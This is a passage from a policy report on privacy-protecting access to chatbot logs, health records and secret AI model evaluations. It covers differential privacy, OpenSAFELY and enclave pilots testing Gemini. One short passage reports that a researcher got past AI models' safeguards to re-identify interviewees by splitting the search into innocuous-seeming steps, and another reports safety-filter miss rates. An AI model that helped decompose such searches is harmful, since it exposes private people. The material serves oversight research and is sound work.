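An analysis with ε₀ = 1 would reach ε = 0.04 if the sample included one conversation in 42. With ε₀ = 5, the sample could include only about one in 3,600. The study reports using this kind of sampling, but its privacy accounting section gives neither *p* nor ε₀, so a reader can't check the total. It also reports δ = 0, whereas the clustering software in the original Urania allowed a positive δ. The team may have changed the method, but the section doesn't explain how.

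The guarantee is weaker for frequent users. Someone with 100 image conversations has a limit of ε = 4 across all of them.

### What developers had released by late 2026

Most usage studies don't use differential privacy. In *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) analysed 14.7 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026 to find out which jobs and household tasks people use AI for. Their system removed identifying details, summarised the conversations, and discarded clusters with fewer than 10 users. They don't describe using differential privacy, even though Google researchers had published Urania a year earlier. Outsiders can read the report and explore interactive charts through Google's *AI & Economy Research Program*, but only a small team can use the final dataset.

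Anthropic has used Clio in a series of economic studies, one of which covered more than four million conversations. In its January 2026 *Economic Index* report, the company used records of people's requests to Claude to estimate which jobs might lose their most skilled tasks (Anthropic, 2026). Iscenko and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use as a comparable project.

Anthropic went further in August 2026 with a pilot that let outside researchers study Claude's usage data. Annamalai and colleagues report that Anthropic published the resulting cluster summaries and plans to admit more researchers. Anthropic also hired outside testers, who couldn't identify any users or find a violation of its threat model. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't cover a researcher, or a researcher's acquaintance, who plants conversations before a study begins. Such a person would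 know the study's topic and timing, which would make the attack easier to plan.

| Release | Main protection | Differential privacy | What outsiders could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook URLs (2020) | Noise and a 100-share cutoff | Yes, per action | Approved researchers could analyse the noisy table |
| Anthropic's Clio paper (2024) | Summaries, minimum cluster sizes, model checks | No | Read the findings |
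| Google's ATLAS (July 2026) | Redaction, summaries, at least 10 users per cluster | None described | Read the report and explore charts |
| Anthropic's pilot (August 2026) | Clio and an outside audit | No | Selected researchers could run studies |
| Google's image study (November 2026) | Urania | Yes, per conversation | Read the findings |

None of these chatbot releases let outsiders run their own queries with a formal privacy guarantee. The Facebook dataset came closest, because approved researchers could run any analysis on the noisy table without using up more of the privacy budget.

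### Releasing the transcripts instead

A company can avoid most of these losses by publishing the text of conversations with the participants' consent, usually after removing names. Researchers can then read exactly what people wrote and change their questions as they go. The main risk is that someone will identify participants, as Li did with some of the scientists Anthropic interviewed about their use of AI.

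Li matched six interviews to publications. A seventh interviewee's project was probably still under review, so that interview could become identifiable when the paper appears. The AI models' safeguards didn't stop the search because Li split it into steps that each looked like ordinary research.

The interview made the scientists easy to identify by prompting them to describe a recent project from start to finish and drawing out more details with follow-up questions. Some criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that might break their employers' rules. Participants had agreed to the release, but the script for the general workforce interviews also included a promise that nothing they said would be "personally attributed" to them. Li asked Anthropic to take the transcripts down, at least temporarily, and to seek consent again. Anthropic clarified the terms of consent in the dataset's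 description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

Wen and Li later verified matches for 3.4% of the full set of interviews. That rate is low, but it is a minimum. Even a few identifications could do real harm if the transcripts concerned illness or crime instead of work. The company also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Consent can also bias the data, because people who agree to share their conversations may use chatbots differently from everyone else. Tamkin and colleagues compared Claude's logs with two public collections and found that WildChat had many requests for help writing image prompts, while LMSYS-1M-Chat had more conversations that tested the models' limits. A safety researcher who relied on LMSYS-1M-Chat could overestimate how often ordinary users try to get around a model's rules.

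### Safety questions for aggregates

Counts and summaries work well for behaviour that appears in many conversations. They can show whether requests for a certain kind of scam are rising, which languages they are written in, or whether a new feature has changed how people misuse a model.

They can also reveal mistakes in safety filters. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to compare a model's rating of how worrying each cluster was with how often Anthropic's filters had flagged its conversations. The filters flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, and they often missed translations of sexual content. They also wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and discussions of how much damage a Dungeons & Dragons monster could do. An outsider could do much of this analysis with noisy counts. If 620 of 2,000 conversations in a cluster are flagged,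 noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 barely changes the 31% rate.

Anthropic once found through Clio that many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were part of a spam operation, which Anthropic shut down. For safety investigations of individual users like this one, Anthropic turns off Clio's minimum cluster sizes and final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace the results to accounts. The public version might show the same cluster if it were large enough, but an outsider couldn't find out who was behind it.

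Rare and severe cases are the biggest gap. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, and differential privacy guarantees this limitation. Suppose a researcher builds an alarm on a release with ε = 0.04 and δ = 0, and it goes off 1% of the time when nobody has asked how to make a pathogen. One such request can raise that to at most 1.04%, and ten to at most 1.5%. The alarm would need at least 98 requests to go off half the time. With ε = 1 the minimum falls to four, though a real system would probably need more.

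Even an exact count may not help much with rare events. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, and one conversation in a million is truly dangerous. In two million conversations, the filter would flag about 200 harmless ones and, at best, two dangerous ones. A researcher who receives only the total of 202 can't tell whether any of those conversations are dangerous unless somebody reads them.

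Outside research on severe misuse therefore needs some access to individual records. A researcher could run her own classifier on the logs by remote execution, and a few vetted reviewers, working under the same controls as the company's safety staff, could read the conversations it flags. She could then publish the number of cases the reviewers confirmed, but not the text. If they confirmed only two, the company would have to decide whether to release that number without noise, since anyone who already suspected a particular user might treat it as confirmation.

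## Deployments on social media data and health records

Researchers have used remote execution for years to study English patients' medical records, and more recently to study how social media platforms choose what to show people. The health projects have produced far more research, and the main reason seems to be who controls the data rather than how good the software is.

### The Christchurch Call and Twitter

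In March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. Governments and technology companies responded with the Christchurch Call, an agreement to remove terrorist and violent extremist content from the internet. They also promised to review whether recommendation algorithms, which pick the posts and videos each user sees, steer people towards such content.

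Twitter was the first platform to plan outside research with OpenMined's software. It had published a study of how its algorithm amplified political content, but most of the data was internal, so other researchers couldn't repeat the analysis. In January 2022, Twitter said in *Investing in privacy enhancing tech to advance transparency in ML* that outsiders would first replicate the study on synthetic data and later, it hoped, on the real data. OpenMined, a nonprofit, said in *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency* that it was still testing whether the technology could do this.

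The Global Partnership on AI wanted to use the same arrangement for a harder question. Its *Transparency mechanisms for social media recommender algorithms* (OECD, 2025), written in late 2022, proposes studying whether recommendations change users' attitudes to extremist content. Platforms constantly test different versions of an algorithm on different users, and researchers could compare those users' later behaviour. Twitter informally offered to run the study as part of its OpenMined project, but talks about how to do it didn't continue.

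The group liked the technology but warned against waiting for it. Twitter had done its political study without it, and governments were already writing laws that the results could have informed. The group also thought that some outsiders would still need access to company systems as auditors, and that researchers would still need to talk to the engineers. For example, an outsider who wants to measure interest in extremist videos needs help from the people who built the platform's detector for such videos.

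In September 2022, New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft launched the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, with OpenMined as the developer. RNZ (2022) quoted Twitter's policy chief calling OpenMined's work "a key building block" for research on algorithms. Microsoft pledged $500,000, according to OpenMined. Elon Musk bought Twitter the next month, and Futurism reported that the company then laid off the whole team driving the partnership.

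Beers and Toner list Twitter among the platforms in the 2023 pilots. But *OpenMined*, the nonprofit's case study published on a British government website, lists deployments only at LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion. Twitter's layoffs probably ended its participation, though the only evidence for that is their timing.

### What researchers learned at Dailymotion and LinkedIn

OpenMined installed a PySyft server at each company and gave four outside researchers access. The first calculated basic statistics about both datasets so that the others could plan their projects. The companies could add the noise for differential privacy by hand or let the software do it. OpenMined included the manual option so that organisations new to the technology could get comfortable with it.

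Dailymotion's dataset listed each video's ID, title and tags, and a measure of how strongly the algorithm had recommended it. The researchers wrote their code on mock data and proposed to test whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and the code, then let the code run. Beers and Toner report that the researchers found the algorithm didn't disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. Because the researchers never saw the underlying data, neither side needed an extensive legal review, which can take longer than the research.

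LinkedIn's dataset was much larger, with about 70 million rows, each recording the top-ranked post in one user's feed during one session. LinkedIn required the researchers to use OpenDP, a library of differentially private calculations, and its data managers set a privacy budget for each query. With this much data, the noise need not have been a serious problem. If a count had an ε of 0.1 and the guarantee covered a single row, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 14, which hardly affects a count of 100,000 job adverts. Protecting a frequent user's whole history would require more noise.

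The initiative published its technical report in 2024. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that the researchers also studied how LinkedIn distributes job adverts from different industries, and compared how evenly LinkedIn and Dailymotion spread attention. On Dailymotion, the top 10% of videos received 75% of the recommendations, so an average video in that group got 27 times as many as an average video in the rest. LinkedIn's recommendations were more evenly spread.

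The LinkedIn and Dailymotion results are hard to compare. LinkedIn users mostly see posts from their own professional circles, which would spread attention widely under almost any algorithm. Dailymotion users choose from one catalogue of videos, where a few hits can dominate. The LinkedIn data also covered only the top post in each session, so it left out what the algorithm did further down the feed.

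More disappointingly, none of the reported findings concerns extremism, the reason for the initiative. The logs recorded what the algorithms had recommended, but to find out whether recommendations radicalise people, researchers would need to know how the same kind of users behave under a different algorithm. The Global Partnership's group had proposed that experiment. PySyft could run the analysis, but a company would have to agree to the experiment and supply the data.

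OpenMined concluded in its case study that privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight of AI. The pilots are good evidence that a willing company can answer outsiders' statistical questions without handing over its data. They are weaker evidence about a company with something to hide, because both platforms had volunteered and could refuse any question. OpenMined also acknowledged in the case study that PySyft wasn't yet ready for pilots on private data without its help, and claimed that differential privacy guaranteed that information about individuals couldn't leak. Differential privacy only limits how much can leak.

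The first phase ended in November 2023. OpenMined wanted to add more platforms and follow content across them. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025) still described a global research network as something the participants would like to build.

### OpenSAFELY

OpenSAFELY has lasted longer and produced much more. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford built it with England's National Health Service (NHS) to study COVID-19. It covers the records of general practitioners (family doctors), which it can link to hospital visits, death certificates and some clinical trials. By December 2024, users had run 181 projects and published 86 peer-reviewed papers, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024). By spring 2026, OpenSAFELY (2026) counted more than 200 projects and 100 published outputs, from about 30 organisations.

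Two software companies, TPP and Optum, store most GP records in England. The records stay in the companies' systems, and researchers' code runs there. Researchers write the code using dummy data, which anyone can try in an online sandbox. The resulting tables and charts stay on a secure server until the researcher asks for their release.

Two trained checkers then review the request separately, looking for small counts and figures that readers could recover by subtraction. OpenSAFELY advises researchers to remove any count of seven or fewer and round the rest to the nearest five. Counts of 44 and 43 would both become 45, so comparing them wouldn't expose the one patient who had left the group. OpenSAFELY provides this checking for all users, so researchers don't have to find and train their own checkers. OpenSAFELY's *Onboarding new users* also describes "co-piloting", in which the team helps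 newcomers through their project.

The platform publishes the code from all past projects, along with a log of the jobs that researchers run. Patients can see how their records are used. If a researcher tries 20 definitions of "severe illness" and reports the one with the most striking result, a suspicious reader can trace the other attempts. Later researchers can also reuse code that the checkers already understand.

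Dummy data causes some of the same problems here as mock assets do elsewhere. A biostatistician quoted by the Science Media Centre complained that real data often has a more complicated structure than the random numbers made to imitate it. Analysts normally check their assumptions by looking at the data, but at OpenSAFELY they have to write code to do the checking, and they write it using dummy data. Suppose a laboratory records every result too low to measure as exactly 5. The real data would have a spike at 5, but dummy data drawn from a smooth curve wouldn't, and a researcher who had never seen the spike might not think to check for one.

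### Opening the health records to other questions

In its first years, OpenSAFELY could support only research related to COVID-19, and expanding it took a legal order more than new technology. NHS England's *Expansion of OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform* explains that the health secretary issued directions requiring NHS England, which runs the health service, to operate a broader pilot. Clifton Rise Family Practice's notice to patients, *The NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service*, says that GP practices using the two companies' systems have had to enable access since July 2025. Six months later, the minutes of OpenSAFELY's (2026) oversight board recorded that over 80% of practices had agreed to activate the service, so the legal requirement had not brought in every practice quickly.

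From February to 30 April 2026, researchers could apply to study any health question. According to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026), the institute first checks that each application is complete, that the applicants have the right accreditation and that the platform can support the proposed work. NHS England, which is legally responsible for the data, then decides. It promised decisions on these applications by 31 May.

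Other groups give advice during the approval process. NHS England's *AGD minutes 23rd April 2026* (2026) show that its data advisory group reviewed six applications in two batches and returned to the question of patients who have opted out of research. NHS England's *PAG minutes 11 August 2026* (2026) show that a group representing GPs supported a University of Nottingham study on the early diagnosis of bowel cancer. If Nottingham had applied in the spring, it had been waiting more than three months by then. Approval can therefore take much longer than running the code, though the team doesn't have to seek it again for every table.

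NHS England's *How to access the OpenSAFELY analytics platform* sets an annual licence fee of £25,000 for 2026/27. Of this, £15,000 is for using the environment, £8,569 for supplying and administering the data, and £1,431 for the application. NHS England calls the fee an interim solution while it works out what the service costs. Grants also pay for development, including £17 million from the Wellcome Trust to add records of talking therapies (University of Oxford, 2026).

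The service's funding is insecure, even though researchers plan years of work around it. In January 2026 the oversight board noted that the NHS contract would expire in November and that staff were hurrying to renew it. The wider pilot runs only until March 2027.

### Medical models that travel to the hospital

MedPerf lets hospitals test AI models on their own patient data. It was built by MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks. For example, the developer of a model that finds tumours in brain scans needs to know whether it works on scans from hospitals that didn't supply its training data. Those hospitals can't easily share their patients' scans, but they can download the model and run it themselves.

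A committee first defines a MedPerf benchmark, including its task, data format and scoring method. Each hospital converts its scans to that format with a program the committee supplies, runs the models on its own computers, and reviews the scores before deciding whether to send them to the MedPerf server. In a 2022 competition on outlining brain tumours, MedPerf tested 41 models at 32 healthcare organisations on six continents. Testing at many hospitals is useful because a model that does well on average may do badly on scans from one manufacturer's scanner.

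This protects the patients but not the model, since every hospital receives a copy. That may not matter for a research prototype, but a company with a commercial model would worry more. MedPerf has also run encrypted models in an enclave, so that the model's owner doesn't have to hand over the weights in readable form. This is close to what an evaluator of a closed language model needs. A hospital that kept the enclave in its own server room could attack the hardware, but it has little reason to do that for a tumour detector. A rival AI company might have a strong reason to steal a frontier model.

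The models are also far smaller than frontier language models, and software can score them by measuring how closely their tumour outlines match a radiologist's. This means nobody has to read long answers that might contain either side's secrets.

### Access to platforms under European law

The Christchurch pilots depended on companies volunteering. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers some access to data. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that she is independent of commercial interests, can protect the data, and is studying a systemic risk such as election manipulation or harm to children. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request.

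The platform can ask the regulator to change the request if it doesn't have the data, or if giving access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. But it has to propose another way to provide what the researcher needs, and the regulator decides. This is the main difference from OpenMined's pilots, where the company's refusal was final.

Detailed rules for access to internal data took effect in October 2025. They let the regulator specify a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where the researcher can analyse sensitive data without taking it away. This protects the platform's users, but if the platform also runs the environment, it may be able to see what the researcher is investigating. The platform could also still supply an incomplete dataset, as Facebook did with its URLs release.

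Some platforms had already built their own environments for research on public posts. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking posts, in August 2024 and directed researchers to its Content Library. Approved researchers can search the library and run code on it, but Meta restricts what they can download. TikTok has a "virtual compute environment", in which researchers test their code on a small sample and then submit it to run on the full data. TikTok checks the results before releasing them. This workflow resembles OpenSAFELY's, except that the company under study checks the results.

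Researchers have complained about slow approvals, missing data and limits on what they can export. In preliminary findings in October 2025, the European Commission said that burdensome procedures and tools at Meta and TikTok often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Meta denied breaking the law. TikTok replied that loosening its safeguards would bring the Digital Services Act into conflict with the EU's privacy law, and asked regulators to explain how to satisfy both. In December the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

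TikTok's objection is reasonable for posts by ordinary people, who may not expect strangers to build a database of what they write. It is less convincing as a reason for incomplete results, since a secure environment is supposed to let researchers use the full data safely.

### What carries over to closed models

OpenSAFELY's practice of publishing code would be useful in model research. Health researchers can publish their code because it contains no secrets, but an evaluator's grading code may give away her questions. She could instead make a cryptographic commitment to the code before the run and publish the code when she retires the benchmark.

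A shared team of trained checkers should also work for AI models. A university that runs one study a year has no reason to train its own. A team that handled every request to several models could build up the necessary knowledge and would remember what earlier researchers had taken out. It could also offer something like co-piloting, so that newcomers don't waste approvals on code that doesn't work.

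These methods suit chatbot logs less well than model tests. OpenSAFELY gives researchers codes for diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, but not doctors' notes, letters or images, which are the hardest material to check. A chatbot log without its free text is little more than a list of accounts and times, so someone has to sort the conversations into categories before a similar system can count them. The researcher then depends on whoever chose the categories.

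NHS England also has different interests from an AI company. It doesn't lose customers when a study finds that a treatment is useless, and no rival health service would gain by copying its data. Its output checkers need to check only whether a result exposes someone's private information. An AI company's checkers would also have to protect trade secrets, which makes it easier to withhold embarrassing results. The Digital Services Act lets a regulator decide trade secret claims, but this works only if the regulator has staff who can tell a real secret from an excuse.

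Public control of the data is the hardest part to copy. Ministers could order NHS England to run the service because it is a public body, and NHS England could then choose the projects. A government institute could host a closed model this way only if the owner sent it the weights, either voluntarily or because a law required it. The Digital Services Act doesn't give researchers a general right to run code on a language model, though a chatbot that searches the web and has enough European users might count as a search engine under the Act. A law could instead let the owner keep the weights but require it to run code that a regulator had approved. X's fine suggests that a determined company could still resist for a long time.

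## Pilots on language models from 2024 to 2026

Like LinkedIn and Dailymotion, the AI companies in these pilots took part voluntarily. The first pilot, in 2024, was a trial run with a public model and public questions. In 2026, Google let outside evaluators use secret questions to test a model whose weights were also secret.

### A rehearsal with GPT-2

OpenMined ran the 2024 trial with staff from AISI and Anthropic. In a real test, Anthropic would want to hide its weights, and AISI might want to hide questions about dangerous biology. The trial used public substitutes for both. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a model from 2019, and AISI supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a collection of biology questions and answers.

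Each organisation set up a small cluster of ordinary servers for its Datasite, which held the asset and a mock version of it. The enclave ran separately on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100. Microsoft and NVIDIA provided the services that verified the attestation. The organisations had to change their firewall rules to let in each other's traffic, and both sides had to approve the connections.

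AISI's questions would have stayed hidden from Anthropic, but Beers and Toner note that Anthropic could read the code that fed them to the model. The researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture, which was harmless because the model is public. Trask and colleagues write in their account of the trial that a real test would have to hide parts of the architecture, and they suggest NNsight as one way to let researchers propose experiments without seeing it.

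### What the 28 minutes measured

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Sending the assets to the enclave, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 26 minutes and 52 seconds, or 96% of the total, writing the computation together and approving it.

Trask and colleagues present this as a baseline for how long two organisations need to agree on a computation. They consider the 71 seconds uninteresting because ordinary engineering could shorten them. Beers and Toner write that the evaluation took "under two hours" once the assets were in the enclave. That would be an odd way to describe 71 seconds, though it is consistent with it, so they may have been timing something else.

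The 96% wouldn't apply to larger tests, because a test with five questions needs hardly any computing. A benchmark with 12,000 prompts would take about two hours on a protected H100 at the speeds that Wang, Waqas and Smith measured. The 27 minutes of discussion would then be 18% of the total time.

The 27-minute figure is more informative, but it is probably too low for a real test, because nobody on the call could lose anything if the reviewers missed a line of code. It also leaves out the time needed to set up the servers, change the firewalls and get permission to take part. Trask and colleagues had listed the time each organisation needed to get its approvals as one of the things the pilot should assess, but they don't give a figure for it. A company deciding whether to offer this kind of access would probably want to know that figure most.

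Even at 27 minutes each, the forty approvals that an exploratory study might need would take 18 hours of calls for everyone involved.

### Gemini and the reserve prompts

Google DeepMind announced the first pilots with real secrets on 27 August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of a Gemini Flash Lite model against confidential benchmarks, using software from OpenMined. The nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran the first evaluation, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second.

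AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark from MLCommons that measures how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. AILuminate has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

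According to the technical report by Trask and colleagues, the pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the enclave was a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one H100. Google streamed the uncompressed weights into the enclave, where Google's own server software ran the model. That software communicated through a Unix domain socket, which connects programs on the same machine without using a network. PySyft managed the approvals and the run.

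AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers, and had its own staff judge them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses. Giving the answers only to AVERI removed one way that hidden inference code could have leaked the questions. AVERI's staff could also notice odd responses that wouldn't show up in a score.

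Much less is public about the second pilot, in which Singapore AISI used a private set of prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Singapore AISI is the Digital Trust Centre, which works with the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority. A national institute might want such prompts because a model trained mostly on American examples could, for example, miss a local ethnic slur. Trask and colleagues describe the handling of prompts and outputs only for AVERI's test, so it isn't clear who judged the model's answers to Singapore's prompts.

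### Missing scores and a small model

Neither the announcement nor the technical report gives the tests' scores, number of prompts, duration or cost. The report gives the slowdown as under 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not a measurement in the pilot.

The scores may be missing partly because MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publish results from any part of AILuminate except official results that MLCommons has already published. The official test uses a group of specially tuned models to grade the answers, whereas AVERI's staff graded them by hand. The rule wouldn't explain why Singapore's scores are also missing. The pilots tested a procedure, but without the scores, outsiders can't learn from them whether Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is safe.

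The model is also small. Isaac and colleagues call it "frontier class", which seems too strong for the light version of a model family. The GPU had 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model had fewer than 40 billion weights if they all had to fit at two bytes each. Anyone who knows the hardware can calculate this limit, which is itself a small leak. At the same precision, a trillion-weight model would need at least 25 such GPUs, or four servers with eight GPUs each.

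Adding more H100s would weaken the protection, because H100s don't encrypt the fast connections between them. Trask and colleagues want to try larger clusters with encrypted connections next. In 2024 they warned that such clusters could create new side channels, since the timing of messages between GPUs might reveal something about the model. Nobody has yet tested this in a pilot with a secret model.

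### What the cryptographic guarantee rests on

Isaac and colleagues write that the enclave lets Google "cryptographically verify" that the test and the model stay private. The technical report describes "cryptographic guarantees" that the evaluator's prompts don't reach the model's owner. In *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks*, Abdullahi (2026) calls the arrangement a "cryptographic wall".

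These claims look too strong given the gaps that the technical report itself lists. Evaluators couldn't inspect or allow-list all of Google's code, nobody outside Google could reproduce the operating system's builds, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. This table shows what AVERI had to rely on when it sent a prompt.

| What AVERI needed to know | What it could rely on | Whom it had to trust |
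| --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine chips produced the hardware evidence | Signatures that trace back to the manufacturers | Intel and NVIDIA |
| The attestation report is valid | Google's verification service | Google |
| The operating system has no way to copy the prompt | Public source code, published hashes and an outside check of the build process | Google and the outside checker |
| Gemini's inference code doesn't leak the prompt | Inspection of some of the code, and the limits of the enclave | Google, for the rest |
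| Nobody has tampered with the server | The data centre's physical security | Google |

Cryptography protects the prompt on its way to the enclave and in the machine's memory. It can also show that a particular software package was running, but AVERI still had to rely on Google's account of what parts of that package did.

The first half of the technical report describes a system with fully reproducible software and no central verification service, which is stricter than the one in the pilot. The report explains where the pilot differed only in the discussion near the end, so it could mislead a hasty reader.

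The pilot also gave Google stronger guarantees than it gave AVERI. Google took little risk because the weights stayed in its data centre and AVERI could run only code that Google had approved. Keeping the prompts secret from Google was the difficult part, and AVERI had to trust Google most for this.

Google probably couldn't have read the prompts by accident, which improves on a zero-logging contract. AVERI accepted the remaining risk, which seems reasonable for a first attempt.

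Google could close some of the gaps fairly easily. Evaluators can now ask Intel instead of Google to verify the report. Google could also sign the operating system in a separate step after building it, so that outsiders could compare the unsigned versions. The gap in the inference code would be much harder to close, because Google would have to replace its proprietary functions or let somebody inspect them.

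AVERI could also check later whether the prompts had leaked. Suppose it chose the pilot's 1,000 prompts at random from the reserve set and kept another 1,000 unused. If a future Gemini model gave unsafe answers to 10% of the unused prompts but only 5% of the pilot's prompts, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. AVERI would need another enclave for this test, since sending the unused prompts through an API would expose them. Finding no gap would suggest that Google hadn't trained on the pilot's prompts, though someone could still have read them.

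### What "double-blind" means here

The Gemini pilots were double-blind only in that AVERI and Google couldn't see each other's material. AVERI knew which model it was testing, and Google knew who was testing it. In a double-blind medical trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who received the real treatment. OpenMined puts "double-blind" in quotation marks in places, and Beers and Toner described the 2024 trial as providing "mutual secrecy", which is more exact.

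A grader who knows that an answer came from Gemini might be too lenient or too harsh in borderline cases. AVERI could avoid this by mixing Gemini's answers with those of other models and removing the labels before grading. An enclave doesn't provide this blinding by itself, although a program inside it could shuffle the answers.

### Reading activations from a larger model

Another pilot tested deeper access on a much larger model. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report that the Brussels think tank Pour Demain studied GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights. The model ran on eight H200 GPUs in an enclave provided by Tinfoil, McCann-Sayles and Verma's company. Pour Demain used vllm-lens, an open-source library from AISI that copies a model's activations while the model runs.

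The experiment took about a third longer in the enclave than without protection. The Python code that copies the activations doesn't run when the GPU replays a recorded step, so vllm-lens has to turn recording off and send each instruction to the GPU separately. This table shows the times Tinfoil published, apparently for a model other than GLM-5.1.

| Software | Unprotected | In the enclave | Extra time |
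| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, with recording | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Recording turned off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Recording turned off, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

For GLM-5.1, the extra time was 6.7% with normal software and 33.4% with vllm-lens. McCann-Sayles and Verma conclude that copying the activations adds little and that turning off recording causes most of the slowdown. Turning it off made the model about three and a half times slower even without the enclave's protection, so an interpretability researcher's own tools would slow her down more than the enclave would. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off recording only for the layers under study, but leave this for future work.

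Tinfoil sells the enclave service, so it has an interest in concluding that the approach works well enough. But the comparison is detailed and fits the earlier finding that most of the delay comes from sending instructions over the encrypted link. The pilot shows less about cooperation between an owner and an evaluator, because GLM-5.1's weights are public and no owner had to decide which activations an outsider could take away.

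| Pilot | Model | Test | Enclave | Secret assets | Published results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2 | Five public biology questions | H100 on Azure | None | Time to approve and run |
| Pour Demain and Tinfoil, 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Reading activations | Eight H200s at Tinfoil | Not the weights | Slowdown |
| AVERI and Google, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Reserve AILuminate prompts | One H100 on Google Cloud | Weights and prompts | Procedure and gaps |
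| Singapore AISI and Google, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Prompts about harm in Singapore | Google Cloud | Weights and prompts | Short description |

None of these pilots gave an outsider access to a secret model's activations, and none ran an agent evaluation.

### People as the bottleneck

In the technical report on the Gemini pilots, Trask and colleagues say that the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review rather than slow hardware, but they don't report how many hours either took. The 2024 timing only weakly supports this claim, because almost any conversation takes longer than asking GPT-2 five questions. The claim is probably right for ordinary benchmarks, though, because protecting a two-hour run adds only about 20 minutes of computing, and two organisations' legal departments are very unlikely to reach an agreement that quickly.

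A report on tests of one small model on one GPU has thirty authors, which gives a rough idea of the labour involved. OpenMined separately thanks Google's security, legal and engineering staff. Later evaluations should need fewer people, since some of this work was specific to the first attempt.

*Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a case study by a designer who worked on OpenMined's software, draws on interviews and workshops held between 2021 and 2023 with potential users, including AI laboratories, nonprofits, policy advisers and academics. The designer found that collaborations struggled even when the enclave worked as intended. People had trouble interpreting the security guarantees and were unsure how the system would enforce their policies. Participants in the 2024 trial had similar complaints, which supports these findings even though a designer may be inclined to notice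 problems that better design could solve.

The designer's prototypes included a page where each organisation could read about a proposed computation, discuss it and vote on it. Another page showed people without technical training how a computation would affect their data. These ideas later informed the 2024 trial.

OpenMined also describes more mundane obstacles. Security departments don't want new holes in their firewalls. Two organisations may update the software at different times and end up with incompatible versions. They may also have conflicting rules about which systems they trust. OpenMined says that academic papers on privacy technology mostly ignore such problems, but that any one of these problems could delay a test by weeks.

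Participants in 2024 asked for something as simple as the padlock that browsers show beside a secure web address, and Trask and colleagues still had this goal in 2026. Such a symbol would save time but could mislead people. The padlock shows that a connection is encrypted, but a fraudulent website can have one too. A similar symbol could have appeared in the Gemini pilot even though nobody outside Google had inspected some of the code.

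Trask and colleagues also hope to avoid the half-hour approval process. Some review is worth keeping, because the reviewers are deciding what the other side will learn. The parties could save more time by approving a type of test once. For example, Google and AVERI could agree on the code, the recipient of the answers and a maximum number of prompts, and AVERI could then submit new prompts each month without another review. A new model would need approval only if its inference code had changed.

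An evaluator who wants to rank 30 models through APIs needs at most 30 accounts, but with enclaves she might have to negotiate a separate legal agreement and code review with each model's owner. Faster chips wouldn't remove the need for these negotiations, so standard contracts would help more.

### What participants' accounts can show

The main accounts of these pilots come from the people who ran them. The Gemini report has 30 authors, and half of them list Google as an affiliation, including the first author, Andrew Trask, who also lists OpenMined. OpenMined names Google as an early funder of PySyft, the software that managed the approvals.

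AVERI, the evaluator, also had connections to the other participants. Its representatives sat on the MLCommons working groups that wrote AILuminate's hazard definitions. Sean McGregor, who co-wrote the Gemini report for AVERI, also co-wrote the benchmark's main paper, *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025). OpenMined lists Miles Brundage, also of AVERI, and Helen Toner among the people who guided PySyft over the years. Toner co-wrote the positive assessment of the 2024 trial, and her research centre funded PySyft early on.

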